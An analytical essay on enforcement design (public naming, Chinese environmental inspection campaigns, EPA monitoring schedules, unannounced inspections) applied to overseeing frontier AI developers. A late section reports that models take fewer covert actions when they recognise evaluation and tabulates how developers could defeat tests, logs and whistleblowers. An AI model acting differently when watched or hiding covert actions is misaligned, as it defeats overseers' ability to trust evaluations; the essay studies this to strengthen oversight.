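A regulator that names many companies will sometimes name the wrong ones. Suppose it tests 1,000 apps, of which 50 break a rule. The test catches 45 of the violators but wrongly flags 5% of the other 950. The regulator would name 45 violators and about 48 innocent companies. If it ran a second, independent test of the same quality on every flagged app and named only the companies whose apps failed both, it would name about 40 violators and two or three innocent companies. The second test takes relatively little work, because it covers only the 93 or so apps that failed the first.

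Companies also need a chance to reply before publication. The Chinese engineers said officials published the bulletin before the company received the detailed report, although Jing and colleagues elsewhere present public listing as a risk for companies that miss the deadline. If publication comes first, a company can correct an error only after customers have seen it. Jing and colleagues recommend better safeguards against unfair decisions. These would slow the process, but a wrongly named company may never recover all the business it loses.

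Publicly naming companies can encourage them to improve only what outsiders measure. Of the Index's 37 indicators, 10 concern information sharing, according to the Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, and each company receives suggestions for raising its score "with relatively modest effort". Publishing a policy takes less work than changing how a model is trained. Disclosure has some value because outsiders can check a published promise, but a better grade for disclosure is weak evidence of a safer model. The experts can choose their own weights for the indicators, which makes the grades harder to game but also harder to compare from year to year.

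A fixed penalty threshold for naming violators also gives employers who know about it a strong reason to bargain their fines below it, for example from $42,000 to $39,000. OSHA's rule gave researchers a clean comparison partly because employers did not know about it. A regulator could prevent this bargaining by publishing every confirmed serious violation, whatever the fine.

Scorecards also go out of date quickly. The experts who graded AI companies for July 2026 considered evidence only up to 3 June, so their grades could not reflect the hacking incidents that the two top-ranked companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed later that summer.

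Readers may pay less attention if lists become long or frequent. Only about 1% of OSHA inspections during Johnson's study led to a fine of $40,000 or more, so a press release about one was still news. A reader is unlikely to remember one app in a bulletin of several hundred. The CAC's partly masked names are even less useful to customers.

The effect of a single OSHA release did not clearly fade. Workplaces near factories above the threshold had 0.42 fewer violations per inspection in the first six months, 0.70 fewer in the next six, 0.37 fewer in the second year and 0.50 fewer in the third. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out some decline. Even so, the effect appears more lasting than that of fines on US paper mills, which fell by more than half in the second year.

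OSHA was less consistent. ENR, a construction industry magazine, reported that OSHA stopped issuing enforcement releases after the change of administration in 2017, and Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) urged the government to restore them. Johnson later described a drop from a few dozen releases a month to four or five. The releases stopped again in January 2025, as Humber noted a few weeks later in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* (2025). By the summer of 2026, OSHA's *News Releases* (2026) again included fines against named employers, among them a brick manufacturer facing $496,000 for exposing workers to silica. OSHA kept inspecting workplaces in the meantime, but employers had less reason to fear publicity.

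## Whether compliance lasts after a campaign ends

A campaign is much easier to justify if companies keep complying after the inspectors leave. Criminologists use the term "residual deterrence" when people keep obeying a rule after a police crackdown ends because they still fear getting caught. A regulator that could rely on this effect could move its staff from one industry to the next and get many months of compliance from one month of enforcement.

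China's central environmental inspections are the best available test of whether compliance lasts after a campaign ends. The teams visited provinces at different times, and monitors recorded air pollution every hour before, during and after each visit. Most studies find that some pollution fell while the teams were there, but they disagree about how much of the improvement lasted.

### How fear fades

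After a crackdown, a company has to guess whether the regulator has become stricter for good or will return to its old ways. The invented regulator from the earlier examples charges $1 million for a month's violation and catches 30% of violations when it is strict and 3% when it is lax. Let *s* be the chance, in the company's view, that the strictness will last. The company then puts its chance of detection at

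0.3*s* + 0.03(1 − *s*).

Suppose *s* is 80% on the day the campaign ends. The company expects a penalty of $246,000 for each month of violation, so it will not break the rule to save $100,000. But it also keeps track of inspections, and inspectors visit in 30% of months if the regulator is still strict and in 3% if it is lax. Each month without a visit multiplies the odds of strictness, *s* / (1 − *s*), by 0.70 / 0.97, or about 0.72. After eight months without a visit, *s* has fallen to about 23% and the expected penalty to $91,000, so breaking the rule is profitable again.

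A company that saves $200,000 a month by violating the rules goes back to violating them after only three quiet months, while one that saves $20,000 keeps complying because the lax regulator's 3% is enough to deter it. Residual deterrence is therefore weakest where violations save the most money. It also depends on companies thinking that the strictness might continue, and they have less reason to think so when a regulator announces an end date, as the CAC does for its AI campaigns.

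### A month under inspection

Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) report in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?* that serving or recently retired officials of provincial or ministerial rank led the central inspection teams. A mayor could not easily refuse officials of that rank. The central government kept each list of provinces to be inspected secret until shortly before the visits, although Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, allow that some plants may have heard up to six weeks ahead.

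In each province, the team opened hotlines, mailboxes and social media channels for tip-offs. It passed each complaint to the city's environmental bureau, which had to verify it while the team watched. If the complaint was accurate, the company could face closure, a cleanup order, a fine or legal action. After leaving, the team sent the province a report on what it had found. Local governments then had 30 days to send the State Council, China's cabinet, a plan for correcting the problems. Provincial leaders had to publish the approved plan and report on progress.

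The first round brought in about 135,000 complaints. Fines averaged about 49,000 yuan ($7,700) for each company punished, which is very little for a power plant. Local officials had more to fear than the companies did, since inspectors interviewed 18,448 officials and held 18,199 accountable, according to the official count that Shen and colleagues cite. Only 875 of these were county leaders or more senior.

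The pressure on a company could continue after an inspection team left, as it did for Laoganma, the sauce maker that Guiyang had shielded from the city's own environmental bureau. The team that arrived in April 2017 received 19 complaints about the company's fumes in three days. City officials summoned the company again in September, more than three months after the on-site inspection had ended, and the province set a deadline in November. Laoganma reportedly solved the problem by installing new technology and moving its factory.

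### Sulphur dioxide near coal plants

Karplus and Wu studied sulphur dioxide, a harmful gas from burning coal, using the air monitors nearest to 973 coal power plants in six provinces. In the version published in 2023, concentrations during inspections were 25% to 52% lower than in cities that inspectors had not yet visited, and afterwards they reverted by 54% to 62%.

The second range is best read as a share of the fall. If it meant a rise from the low point, a plant that had gone from 100 to 75 would climb to at least 115, well above its starting level, and "revert" would be an odd word for that. With a starting level of 100, the published ranges give these results:

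| Fall during the inspection | Level during the inspection | Level after 54% of the fall is undone | Level after 62% of the fall is undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75 | 88.5 | 90.5 |
| 52% | 48 | 76.1 | 80.2 |

So on average, about 10 to 24 points of the improvement remained. But an average over several months can hide a steady return to the old level. The 2020 working paper splits the time after the inspectors left into shorter periods. Its estimates, converted from logarithms, are as follows.

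| Period | Sulphur dioxide (level before the inspection = 100) | Share of the fall undone |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors on site | 78 | – |
| Weeks 0 to 11 afterwards | 84 | 27% |
| Weeks 12 to 23 | 91 | 61% |
| Weeks 24 to 36 | 103 | All of it |

The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from 100, so by this estimate the residual deterrence had disappeared after six to nine months.

The estimated size of the initial fall varies between versions of this research. The working paper reports a fall of 25 to 27 log points, or 22% to 24%. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Local official and polluter accountability in China's environmental inspections*, reports 35% to 39%. The estimate evidently depends heavily on the statistical method. The evidence for the rebound is stronger, because it appears in all three versions.

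Plants could revert easily because about 80% already had scrubbers, which a manager could switch on when the team arrived and off when it left. Scrubbers remove almost all the sulphur dioxide from a plant's exhaust when they work properly, but running one costs a quarter of a generator's profit margin, by one estimate that Karplus and Wu cite.

Some plants also cut production. Karplus and Wu tracked this through emissions of nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with output at plants that do not filter them. Output seems to have dropped by 3% to 7% during the inspections, too little to explain the fall in sulphur dioxide. It then seems to have run 3% to 6% above normal for nearly six months. Plants had yearly production quotas to meet, so they probably postponed some production, and the pollution that came with it, until the inspectors had gone.

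*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2021), a short brief on the same research, reports that tip-offs did not make the improvement last longer. Residents complained about everything from barbecue stalls to aluminium smelters, but the coal plants that had polluted most were no more likely than others to attract complaints. Sulphur dioxide is invisible, so neighbours could hardly tell whether a scrubber was running. The environment ministry could tell from the emissions data it received, but pollution still returned.

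Compliance can also lapse quickly when routine enforcement stops. A US government shutdown that began in late 2018 sent nearly 600 federal pollution inspectors home for more than a month. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025) report in *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown* that coal plants polluted more during that time and returned to normal once inspections resumed. If a company can stop complying quickly and easily, years of steady inspection may leave little more lasting deterrence than a month-long campaign.

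### Plants that outrank the city

Once the central team had left, the city's environmental bureau was again in charge, and the owners of some plants outranked it. Karplus and Wu separated state-owned plants that answered to national or provincial authorities from those that answered to the city or a lower level. While the inspectors were on site, the higher-ranking plants cut pollution about as much as the others. In roughly the first 11 weeks after the inspectors left, pollution from the higher-ranking plants was about 13% below its level before the inspection, compared with 18% for all other plants. The difference then disappeared.

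This fits the idea that managers consider who will punish them next. Managers of a plant owned by the central government could be fairly sure the city would not punish them, while managers of a city-owned plant had to wait to find out whether their own superiors had become stricter.

The evidence for this idea is not strong. The gap narrowly misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. When Karplus and Wu analysed each type of owner separately, pollution at plants with scrubbers was below the old level by similar amounts in those first weeks: 12% at higher-ranking state plants, 15% at city-level ones and 14% at private ones. The published version still finds that pollution rose faster at centrally controlled plants than at locally controlled ones, and suggests that the local ones may have kept their output down after the inspection.

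Karplus and Wu propose that the central government supervise the high-ranking companies itself. It moved toward this in the second round by directly inspecting two of them, China Minmetals and China National Chemical Corporation. Wu found that such direct attention may have prolonged the effect.

### Why another study found lasting falls

Feng and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion about sulphur dioxide, using daily data from 285 cities between January 2013 and April 2019. Their main measure was China's air quality index, which reflects whichever pollutant is worst that day. The index dropped by only about 2.7 points, from an average of 79.5, when the inspectors arrived, and that estimate is only marginally significant.

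They then looked at six pollutants over the 12 months after the teams left. Sulphur dioxide and PM10 (coarse dust and smoke) were slightly higher than expected in the first month, but lower than expected from the second month to the twelfth. Fine particles fell in some months and not in others, carbon monoxide did not change significantly, and nitrogen dioxide and ozone were higher in most months.

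Feng and colleagues suggest that companies first rushed to make up lost production and then adopted cleaner methods. They also think local officials focused on the pollution residents complain about, since people can see dust and smell concentrated sulphur dioxide.

The two studies could both be right, because they measured different things. In a hypothetical city, coal power plants emit 40 units of sulphur dioxide and small factories emit 60. During an inspection, the power plants cut their emissions to 30, and officials permanently close a fifth of the small factories, which cuts the factories' emissions to 48. Afterwards the power plants return to 40, so city-wide emissions are 88, a lasting fall of 12%. A monitor beside a power plant would detect little of that fall.

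The disagreement could also come from differences in method. To estimate the immediate effect, Feng and colleagues fitted a flexible curve to several years of pollution data and looked for a sudden drop when the inspectors arrived. This works if nothing else changed at that moment, but they found significant changes in four of their seven checks on weather and holidays. The days were warmer, with less rain and weaker winds. They adjusted for the weather, but if the adjustment was imperfect, the still, dry air could have hidden part of the inspections' effect.

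Their result for the following year has a more serious weakness. Inspectors had visited every province by September 2017, so the last 19 months of data had no uninspected cities for comparison. China was also tightening its emission standards for coal plants. Karplus and Wu found that sulphur dioxide was falling anyway between 2015 and 2018, and they credit those standards. If some provinces tightened them sooner than others, Feng's estimate of the inspections' effect could include part of the fall caused by the standards.

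Karplus and Wu's comparison has the opposite problem. It could make a lasting improvement look temporary if cities still waiting for an inspection cleaned up in advance. Suppose pollution in an inspected city falls from 100 to 75 and stays there, while pollution in a waiting city falls from 100 to 90 as its inspection approaches. The gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 15, and a researcher who looked only at the gap would conclude that 40% of the improvement had vanished. Karplus and Wu did see signs that some comparison cities had reduced their pollution when inspections began elsewhere.

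Other studies reach different conclusions. Zhou, Feng and Chen (2021), in *Deterrent Effect of Central Environmental Supervision System*, describe the improvement during the inspection month as temporary. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* reports falls in PM10, fine particles and carbon monoxide but none in sulphur dioxide, for which Karplus and Wu found a large effect. *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality* finds a sustained improvement and attributes it to better routine regulation after the inspections.

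Studies of the same inspections disagree so much that a lasting fall in any single pollutant is uncertain. The evidence that pollution returned near coal plants is stronger, because the data come from close to the source and there is a plausible account of what the managers did. Other polluters may have behaved differently, since temporary compliance is unusually easy for a coal plant with an idle scrubber.

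### Powerful firms and repeated inspections

In December 2017, after the first round of inspections, the central government announced that they would continue every few years, which turned a one-off crackdown into a regular campaign. Shen and colleagues (2025) argue that the prospect of another round keeps influential firms compliant between visits.

Before the inspections, continuous monitors had not been enough to do this. The 2023 version of the study compares firms in the same province that had the same output but made up different shares of their cities' industry. A factory that makes 1% of a large city's industrial output might be the same size as one that makes 11% of a small city's, and officials in the small city have more reason to protect theirs.

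Each extra percentage point was associated with about 7% more violations before the inspections. (The text of the 2023 version gives 0.07%, but the regression uses roughly the logarithm of violations, so its coefficient of 0.066 corresponds to nearly 7%.) The factory in the small city would therefore have committed almost twice as many violations as its twin in the large one. In 2017 and 2018, the estimated difference per percentage point was 0.2% and indistinguishable from zero.

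Shen and colleagues also found that, after the inspections, influential firms received penalties somewhat more often than other firms did. This suggests that local bureaus had become more willing to act against influential firms, which would matter more for lasting compliance than anything the central team did during its month in the province.

Shen's result concerns the gap between firms, not the total amount of pollution. If, for example, an influential firm goes from 130 violations a year to 115 and a less influential one goes from 100 to 115, the gap closes but the total stays the same. The result is therefore compatible with Karplus and Wu's, and a regulator that wants cleaner air needs to know both the gap and the total.

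The timing also limits what the study can prove about repetition. The data in the 2023 version end in 2018, after firms had heard that the inspectors would return but before the second round began in 2019. The gap had begun to narrow in 2016, well before the government announced any repeat, so the expectation of another round cannot explain the whole change. Only the 2018 results reflect the effect that the theory predicts.

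Shen and colleagues also had no uninspected firms to compare with, because they chose to compare firms within a province and inspectors visited whole provinces at once. Any other national change that made local protection harder, such as stricter emission standards, could have contributed to the result. The study is good evidence that influential firms lost an advantage around the time of the inspections, but weaker evidence that the inspections were the only cause.

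Wu found that when inspectors returned about two years after their first visit, central scrutiny had a smaller effect, apparently because plants had learned how serious the campaign was and adjusted their expectations. This complicates the theory of regularised campaigns. Repeated inspections make the threat of another more believable, but companies also learn from them how little may happen in between.

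### Warnings to places not yet inspected

A campaign that moves from province to province can also influence places the inspectors have not reached. Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Credible signaling to promote local compliance*, argue that local governments in China often do not know how serious the central government is about a policy, because they hear many announcements and find it hard to tell which ones will lead to punishment. Seeing officials punished elsewhere gives them a reason to correct problems before inspectors arrive.

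Zhu and Wang found that completed waves of inspections encouraged local governments to act early and reduced pollution in the long run. The response depended heavily on a local government's geographic and administrative distance from the source of the signal.

If early action was common, studies that compare against cities still waiting for the campaign underestimate its benefits, because those cities benefited too. But the warning may be much weaker after a full round, because local officials can then judge the central government's resolve from their own experience. The second round could still send a new signal if punishments were more severe or the targets were different, such as the large state-owned companies.

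### When the effects last

A company that is thinking of going back to its old ways has three possible costs to consider. The local regulator may catch it, the next campaign may punish it for what it did in the meantime, and it may have to pay to undo the changes it made. Let *p* be the chance of a penalty from the local regulator before the next campaign and *h* the chance that the next campaign penalises the old violation. *f* is the penalty, *w* the weight the company puts on a penalty that far in the future, and *R* the cost of undoing the change. If *b* is what the company saves by reverting until the next campaign, it keeps complying when

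(*p* + *w* × *h*) × *f* + *R* > *b*.

The figures below are invented. Suppose the next campaign is two years away, reverting saves the company $500,000 over that time, and the penalty is $1 million. If the company discounts the future by a factor of 0.8 a year, *w* is 0.64.

| Situation | *p* | *h* | *R* | Expected cost of reverting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak local regulator, fix easy to undo | 10% | 30% | 0 | $292,000 | Reverts |
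| Stricter local regulator | 35% | 30% | 0 | $542,000 | Keeps complying |
| Next campaign punishes more old violations | 10% | 70% | 0 | $548,000 | Keeps complying |
| Fix costly to undo | 10% | 30% | $250,000 | $542,000 | Keeps complying |

A campaign can have a lasting effect by changing the local regulator, and the penalties in Shen's data suggest that this happened to some extent. A company that sees its own city issuing fines when no campaign is under way doesn't have to guess what the central government intends. Feng and colleagues found that inspections improved air quality more in cities with cleaner relations between officials and businesses. The central government can help by checking on the local regulator after the inspection team leaves, as it did when it required public plans for correcting the problems.

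Repeating the campaign helps mainly if inspectors check what happened while they were away. If they check only current emissions, a coal plant can run its scrubber for one month every few years and pass each time. China's monitors keep hourly records, so a returning team could examine any month since its last visit and penalise the plant for violations it finds. A surprise visit also works if the plant needs more time to comply than the warning gives it. Six weeks' warning is long enough to switch on a scrubber, but may not be long enough to build one.

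Compliance is most likely to last when it would be expensive to undo, because it then doesn't depend on fear of enforcement. Laoganma was unlikely to move its factory back after the inspectors left. Lasting physical changes may also explain why injuries at California workplaces stayed lower for at least five years after one random inspection, since a guard fitted to a machine tends to stay there. A regulator that has only a month can therefore achieve more by making companies replace equipment or change how they work than by demanding clean readings during its visit, though few companies can finish such changes in that time.

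## Whether companies comply only while they are watched

A coal plant can game an enforcement campaign by running its scrubber only while inspectors are in town. A company can game continuous enforcement in the same way if it knows when the next check will come. How often a regulator checks is therefore a separate question from whether the company can predict the checks.

Suppose a regulator can measure a factory's emissions on one day in six. If the factory knows which day, it has to comply only on that day, however large the fine. If it doesn't know, it faces a one-in-six chance of detection every day, and a fine of more than six times what it saves by violating for a day makes it comply every day, with no extra work by the regulator.

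### A calendar that polluters can read

The EPA has long measured American air on a fixed schedule. It limits particulate pollution, the fine dust and soot in outdoor air, and judges each county by readings from monitors that state and local agencies run. Many monitors collect particles on a filter that staff must take to a laboratory. In 1993 the EPA put the yearly cost of a site at about $41,000 if it sampled daily and $21,000 if it sampled every sixth day. It let many sites use the cheaper schedule, and it publishes each year's sampling dates in advance.

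Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days near sites that sample the air one day in six. The satellite passes at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles in the air block. Between 2001 and 2013, it detected 1.6% less particulate pollution on sampling days than on other days in the areas surrounding 1,193 of these sites, a difference about as large as that between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly the same across the five unmonitored days.

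Hardly anything else in the weather or the economy repeats every six days, so the sampling schedule very likely causes the gap. Zou found no gap near sites that sampled every day, or near monitors that followed the six-day calendar but measured toxic pollutants with no legal limit. When an agency retired a six-day monitor, the gap there closed, although the national calendar continued. Pollution rose on the old sampling days and barely changed on the others, which suggests that polluters had been cutting emissions on sampling days rather than shifting them to other days.

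The gap averaged only 1.6%, but it was much larger where it could affect whether a county met the annual standard. It exceeded 7% after a month in which the county's readings had been above the standard, and it disappeared when readings were far below. Suppose a county's air is 7% cleaner on every sampling day than on other days. If its true average is 15.5 micrograms per cubic metre, its monitors record about 14.6, just under the 15 that the standard then allowed. Few counties could sustain so wide a gap for the three years over which the EPA averages its readings, but a smaller gap would be enough for a county closer to the limit.

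More frequent checks helped even though they were just as predictable. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Zou still found a significant response at three-day sites far from any daily monitor, so doubling the frequency made gaming less common but did not end it.

### How local governments helped

The EPA penalises counties rather than individual factories for dirty air. A county that exceeds the limits has to impose stricter permits on its plants and can lose federal approval for highway projects. Local governments therefore have a motive to reduce pollution on monitored days, and they have access to recent readings. One factory among many would gain little by slowing down on those days, and factories seldom see last month's readings.

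Zou found that local agencies used the sampling schedule when deciding whether to issue air quality alerts, which ask residents to drive less and save energy when officials expect bad air. The agencies have some discretion over when to issue an alert, and were about 10% more likely to do so on a sampling day. Zou estimates that the schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 alerts in the data. Earlier research in the San Francisco Bay Area had found that such alerts cut daily traffic by 3% to 3.5%.

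A hundred alerts in ten years are too few to explain a nationwide gap, so some industries probably adjusted too. Counties with many makers of wood products were especially likely to have large gaps. These plants run at only about 60% of capacity and can postpone a day's work, which would be expensive for a coal plant that runs around the clock. Zou suspects that officials may have coordinated factories as well as drivers, but has no direct evidence.

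This limits what a random calendar could achieve. Staff need notice to prepare the filters, so the EPA would have to tell the local agencies the dates. Those agencies have a reason to share them because they want the county to pass, even though they carry out the checks, whereas in the earlier deterrence examples the company alone decided whether to comply.

### Unannounced visits that companies can foresee

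American nursing homes do not know the date of their next inspection, but they know roughly when it is due. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes reduce their effort after an inspection, when another is unlikely, and increase it as the next one approaches. Patients' survival rises and falls in the same pattern, so the extra effort goes beyond paperwork.

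A regulator that visits each company twice a year on random dates has a similar problem. If both visits happen by March, the company knows that nobody will come until January. The regulator can avoid this by giving every month the same chance of a visit, regardless of earlier visits, so that a company inspected last week is as likely to be inspected next month as any other. But if that chance is one in twelve, about 12% of companies would go two years without a visit, which may be too long for a dangerous plant.

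Two field trials varied the predictability and frequency of inspections separately. In Chile, the government bans sales of hake, a fish, every September while it breeds. For *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) arranged for inspectors to visit 83 groups of market vendors during the 2015 ban. One lottery decided whether inspectors visited a group on a fixed weekly schedule or on varying days, and another decided whether they came once a week or several times. Vendors caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Trained shoppers posed as customers and tried to buy hake to find out what vendors did when no inspector was present.

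Visits on a fixed schedule became less effective as the month went on, because vendors moved their hake sales to other days and markets. Frequent visits also worked less well than infrequent ones. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak argue that this is because vendors learn from each visit how inspectors search. Many vendors stopped displaying hake but would still sell it from a hidden supply. In a simulation of their model, frequent visits do better again once vendors have learned all they can. The result is therefore a warning about short campaigns more than about frequent inspection in general, since during a month of intense visits companies may mainly learn how to hide violations.

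In *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to set up drunk-driving checkpoints either always on the best road or on three roads in random rotation. They also randomised whether a station ran one, two or three checkpoints a week. Rotating checkpoints cut night-time accidents by 17% and deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Accidents in the areas with rotating checkpoints stayed lower for the 90 days after the crackdown ended.

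Rotation worked partly because Rajasthan's drivers had rarely seen a checkpoint and had to learn where the police might be. Banerjee and colleagues calculate that if drivers had known from the start how intense and long the crackdown would be, the best plan would have been a 20-day burst with 90% of checkpoints on one road. Surprise is therefore not always better, even for the same offence.

### When to announce a check

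In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, the economist Edward Lazear (2006) works out when an enforcer should announce its checks. He compares exams to speed traps, because a school can test only part of a subject, just as the police can watch only part of a road. If the school announces the questions, pupils learn only those answers. If it keeps them secret, pupils may learn the whole subject, or they may not study at all because each topic is so unlikely to appear.

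The same choice arises in safety testing. Suppose a model has 200 possible faults, each costing the developer $100,000 to fix, and a regulator has time to test for 20 of them. If the regulator keeps secret which 20 it will test for, each fault has a 10% chance of discovery.

| Fine for each fault found | Expected fine per fault if the list is secret | Faults fixed if the list is secret | Faults fixed if the regulator announces the list |
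|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $50,000 | 0 | 20 |
| $1.5 million | $150,000 | 200 | 20 |

Announcing the list gets 20 repairs instead of none with the lower fine, but loses 180 with the higher one. Lazear's rule is to concentrate incentives for those who find it hard to act, which for struggling pupils means telling them exactly what the test requires. A regulator with weak penalties is much like a school with struggling pupils, so an announced crackdown can work better than thinly spread inspections. A regulator with strong penalties should publish its rules, so that developers know what counts as a breach, but keep the test questions and dates secret.

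*Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* gives another reason to keep the timing of safety inspections secret. Ball and Knoepfle model an employer that inspects a worker on a long project and fires anyone it catches shirking. In their model, predictable inspections are best when effort mainly produces breakthroughs, and random ones are best when effort mainly prevents breakdowns. Guarding model weights and testing for dangerous behaviour are mostly ways of preventing breakdowns.

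### Monitors that never stop

If predictable gaps in monitoring are the problem, a regulator could measure continuously. China did this with its smokestack monitors. An earlier comparison of the monitors' readings with on-site checks found no significant manipulation, but satellite evidence is less reassuring.

In July 2014 China lowered its sulphur dioxide limit for coal plants from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most regions and 50 in the most polluted and populous ones. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, compared readings from the plants' own monitors with satellite readings of the surrounding air. They used 35 fairly isolated plants, each accounting for at least half of the coal power capacity within 35 km. The figures below are their estimates converted from logarithms.

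| Isolated plants | Fall on the plants' own monitors | Fall in the satellite readings |
|---|---|---|
| All 35 | 31% | 17% |
| Regions with a limit of 200 | 28% | 19% |
| Regions with a limit of 50 | 40% | None |

The top row alone is poor evidence of cheating, because the satellite also picks up sulphur dioxide from other nearby sources, which makes a real cut at one plant look smaller. When Karplus and colleagues kept only plants with at least 70% of local capacity, the reported and satellite-measured falls matched almost exactly in the regions with the milder limit, at about 24%.

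The bottom row is more suspicious because plants under the strictest limit reported the largest improvement, while the satellite detected none. Some managers may have falsified their readings or left out bad hours, for which the penalties had historically been lower than for breaking the limit. Others may have moved production to boilers without a monitor, which would mislead the regulator even if every reported reading were accurate. Reported compliance in these regions also improved markedly after periods of missing data averaging 19 days.

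Karplus and colleagues call the pattern suggestive of misreporting, and that caution seems right. Judging by the number of monthly readings, only about seven of the 35 plants were in the strict regions, and the satellite estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real fall of up to about 17%. Monitors also showed nearly half the plants in those regions still over the limit in June 2016, so even if managers were falsifying readings, many did not report compliance.

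American agencies could defeat a monitor more simply, by leaving it off. The EPA normally lets a monitor miss up to 25% of its required samples in each calendar quarter, and it ignores the missing days when it calculates averages. Suppose a county's air contains 13 micrograms of fine particles per cubic meter on 90 days and 40 on the other ten. The true average is 15.7. If the monitor is off for eight of the ten bad days, the recorded average is 13.6, and the county has used less than a third of the missed days it is allowed.

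*What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) begins with a pollution monitor on a firehouse in Jersey City. The monitor stopped for 13 days in September 2013, just as officials closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge and caused a huge traffic jam. An EPA investigation blamed faulty equipment. But over seven years, the same monitor had tended to be off around pollution alerts. It normally recorded data on 88% of days, and that share was nearly 29 percentage points lower on alert days. When the researchers assigned the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the trials produced a difference as large as the real one.

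They then tested 1,359 monitors that were supposed to run every day. With so many tests, dozens of monitors would look suspicious by chance alone, so they corrected for this and looked for patterns that chance would not produce. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas. Within a state, a monitor was 64% more likely to be suspicious if its county had already broken the federal limits.

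EPA officials suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance before a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues reply that such maintenance would make the monitors miss the peaks they were meant to record. Their method cannot prove intent, but the EPA does not need that proof to start filling in missing days from nearby monitors instead of ignoring them. Nearby monitors could be used to estimate 39% of the missing values, and these estimates put fine particles at the suspicious monitors above 15 micrograms on 23% of the missing days. Mu and colleagues also consider using satellite readings to deter shutdowns.

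Giving outsiders control of monitoring may not be enough either. China's central government transferred air monitoring stations from local governments to private firms it selected. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that local governments then began giving those firms other business. According to the paper's slides, the chance that a firm won a contract from a government it monitored rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5%. After such contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6%, while satellite readings did not change. The reform stopped local governments from choosing their monitors, as the Gujarat trial stopped polluters from choosing their auditors, but local governments could still pay for good results through other contracts.

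In both China and the United States, researchers found the problem by comparing official measurements with measurements that the regulated party could not influence. More frequent readings from the official monitors would not have exposed it.

### What different checks can reveal about AI developers

An AI developer can prepare for a test as a factory can prepare for an inspection, for example by submitting a version with stricter safeguards than customers will get. App companies in China reportedly did something similar by switching off intrusive functions during reviews. Recent models can also behave differently when they detect a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being evaluated. Keeping the date secret from the developer doesn't prevent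 this if the questions still look like a test.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known industrial example of complying only while watched. Their software detected when a car was undergoing a laboratory emissions test and cut pollution until the test ended. Measurements on ordinary roads showed higher emissions. An AI regulator likewise needs evidence from outside official tests, and the main sources of that evidence have different weaknesses.

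| Source of evidence | What it can reveal best | How a developer could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled evaluation | Whether a model can do something dangerous | Submit a special version, or train the model on likely questions |
| Unannounced check | Whether customers get the version that officials tested | Recognise the officials' accounts and treat them differently |
| Records of real use | How often failures happen in practice | Record less, or lose the records of a bad week |
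| Protected whistleblowers | What managers knew and decided | Tell very few people, or frighten those who know |

Scheduled evaluations are still the best way to look for dangerous abilities. A thorough test for help with biological weapons takes specialists, secure facilities and weeks of access to the model, which officials can hardly arrange without notice. But they can keep the questions secret and require the developer to prove that it releases the same weights they tested. If a model helps with a weapon during a test, it has the ability, while a refusal may mean only that it detected the test.

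Officials can make unannounced checks without visiting the developer. They can open an ordinary customer account, as the shoppers in Chile posed as customers, and send the model requests on random days. Suppose the model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in the official evaluation but only 93% of the same requests through ordinary accounts. The regulator would then know that the evaluation makes the model look safer than it is in ordinary use, much as Zou's satellite data showed that the air was cleaner on sampling days than on other days. It would still have to find out whether the developer had changed the product or the model had recognised the test. Officials would also need access inside the company to check models that only the developer's staff can use.

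Records of real use are better than evaluations for finding rare failures. If a model fails dangerously in one conversation in 100,000, an evaluation of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including a failure, while a random sample of 300,000 real conversations has about a 95% chance. Recognising the failure at that scale requires automatic screening, and users have a legitimate interest in privacy. The records also cannot reveal an ability that nobody has tried to use, so a clean log is weak evidence that a model could not help with a weapon. Since the developer usually keeps the logs, the regulator should treat an unexplained gap as a reason to investigate, which the EPA did not do with its missing days.

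Employees can report things that no test or log would contain, such as a manager's decision to skip a test before a launch or to send the regulator a special version. They are at work all year, so a company cannot time its good behaviour around them. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because staff may have seen nothing wrong or may be afraid to report it, even with legal protection like California's. A tip can be mistaken, but it can tell officials where to look. If an engineer says that the company weakened a safeguard the week after an evaluation, officials know which week's records to demand.

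## Whether lessons from factories hold for fast-changing AI models

Most of the evidence on enforcement comes from power plants, factories and other workplaces. Frontier AI developers differ from power plants in four ways that could change which style of enforcement works better. Only a few such companies exist, there is no agreed way to measure how safe their models are, they release new models every few weeks, and one bad release could cause irreversible harm.

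### A handful of companies

Campaigns make the most sense for regulators with too few staff to watch every company. But Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that oversight of frontier AI can focus on the five to ten biggest companies, because few others can afford the chips. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers. Random crackdowns looked attractive when a regulator could inspect only five companies in 100. The small number of frontier developers favours continuous inspection, because a regulator that can inspect all of them has little reason to skip any.

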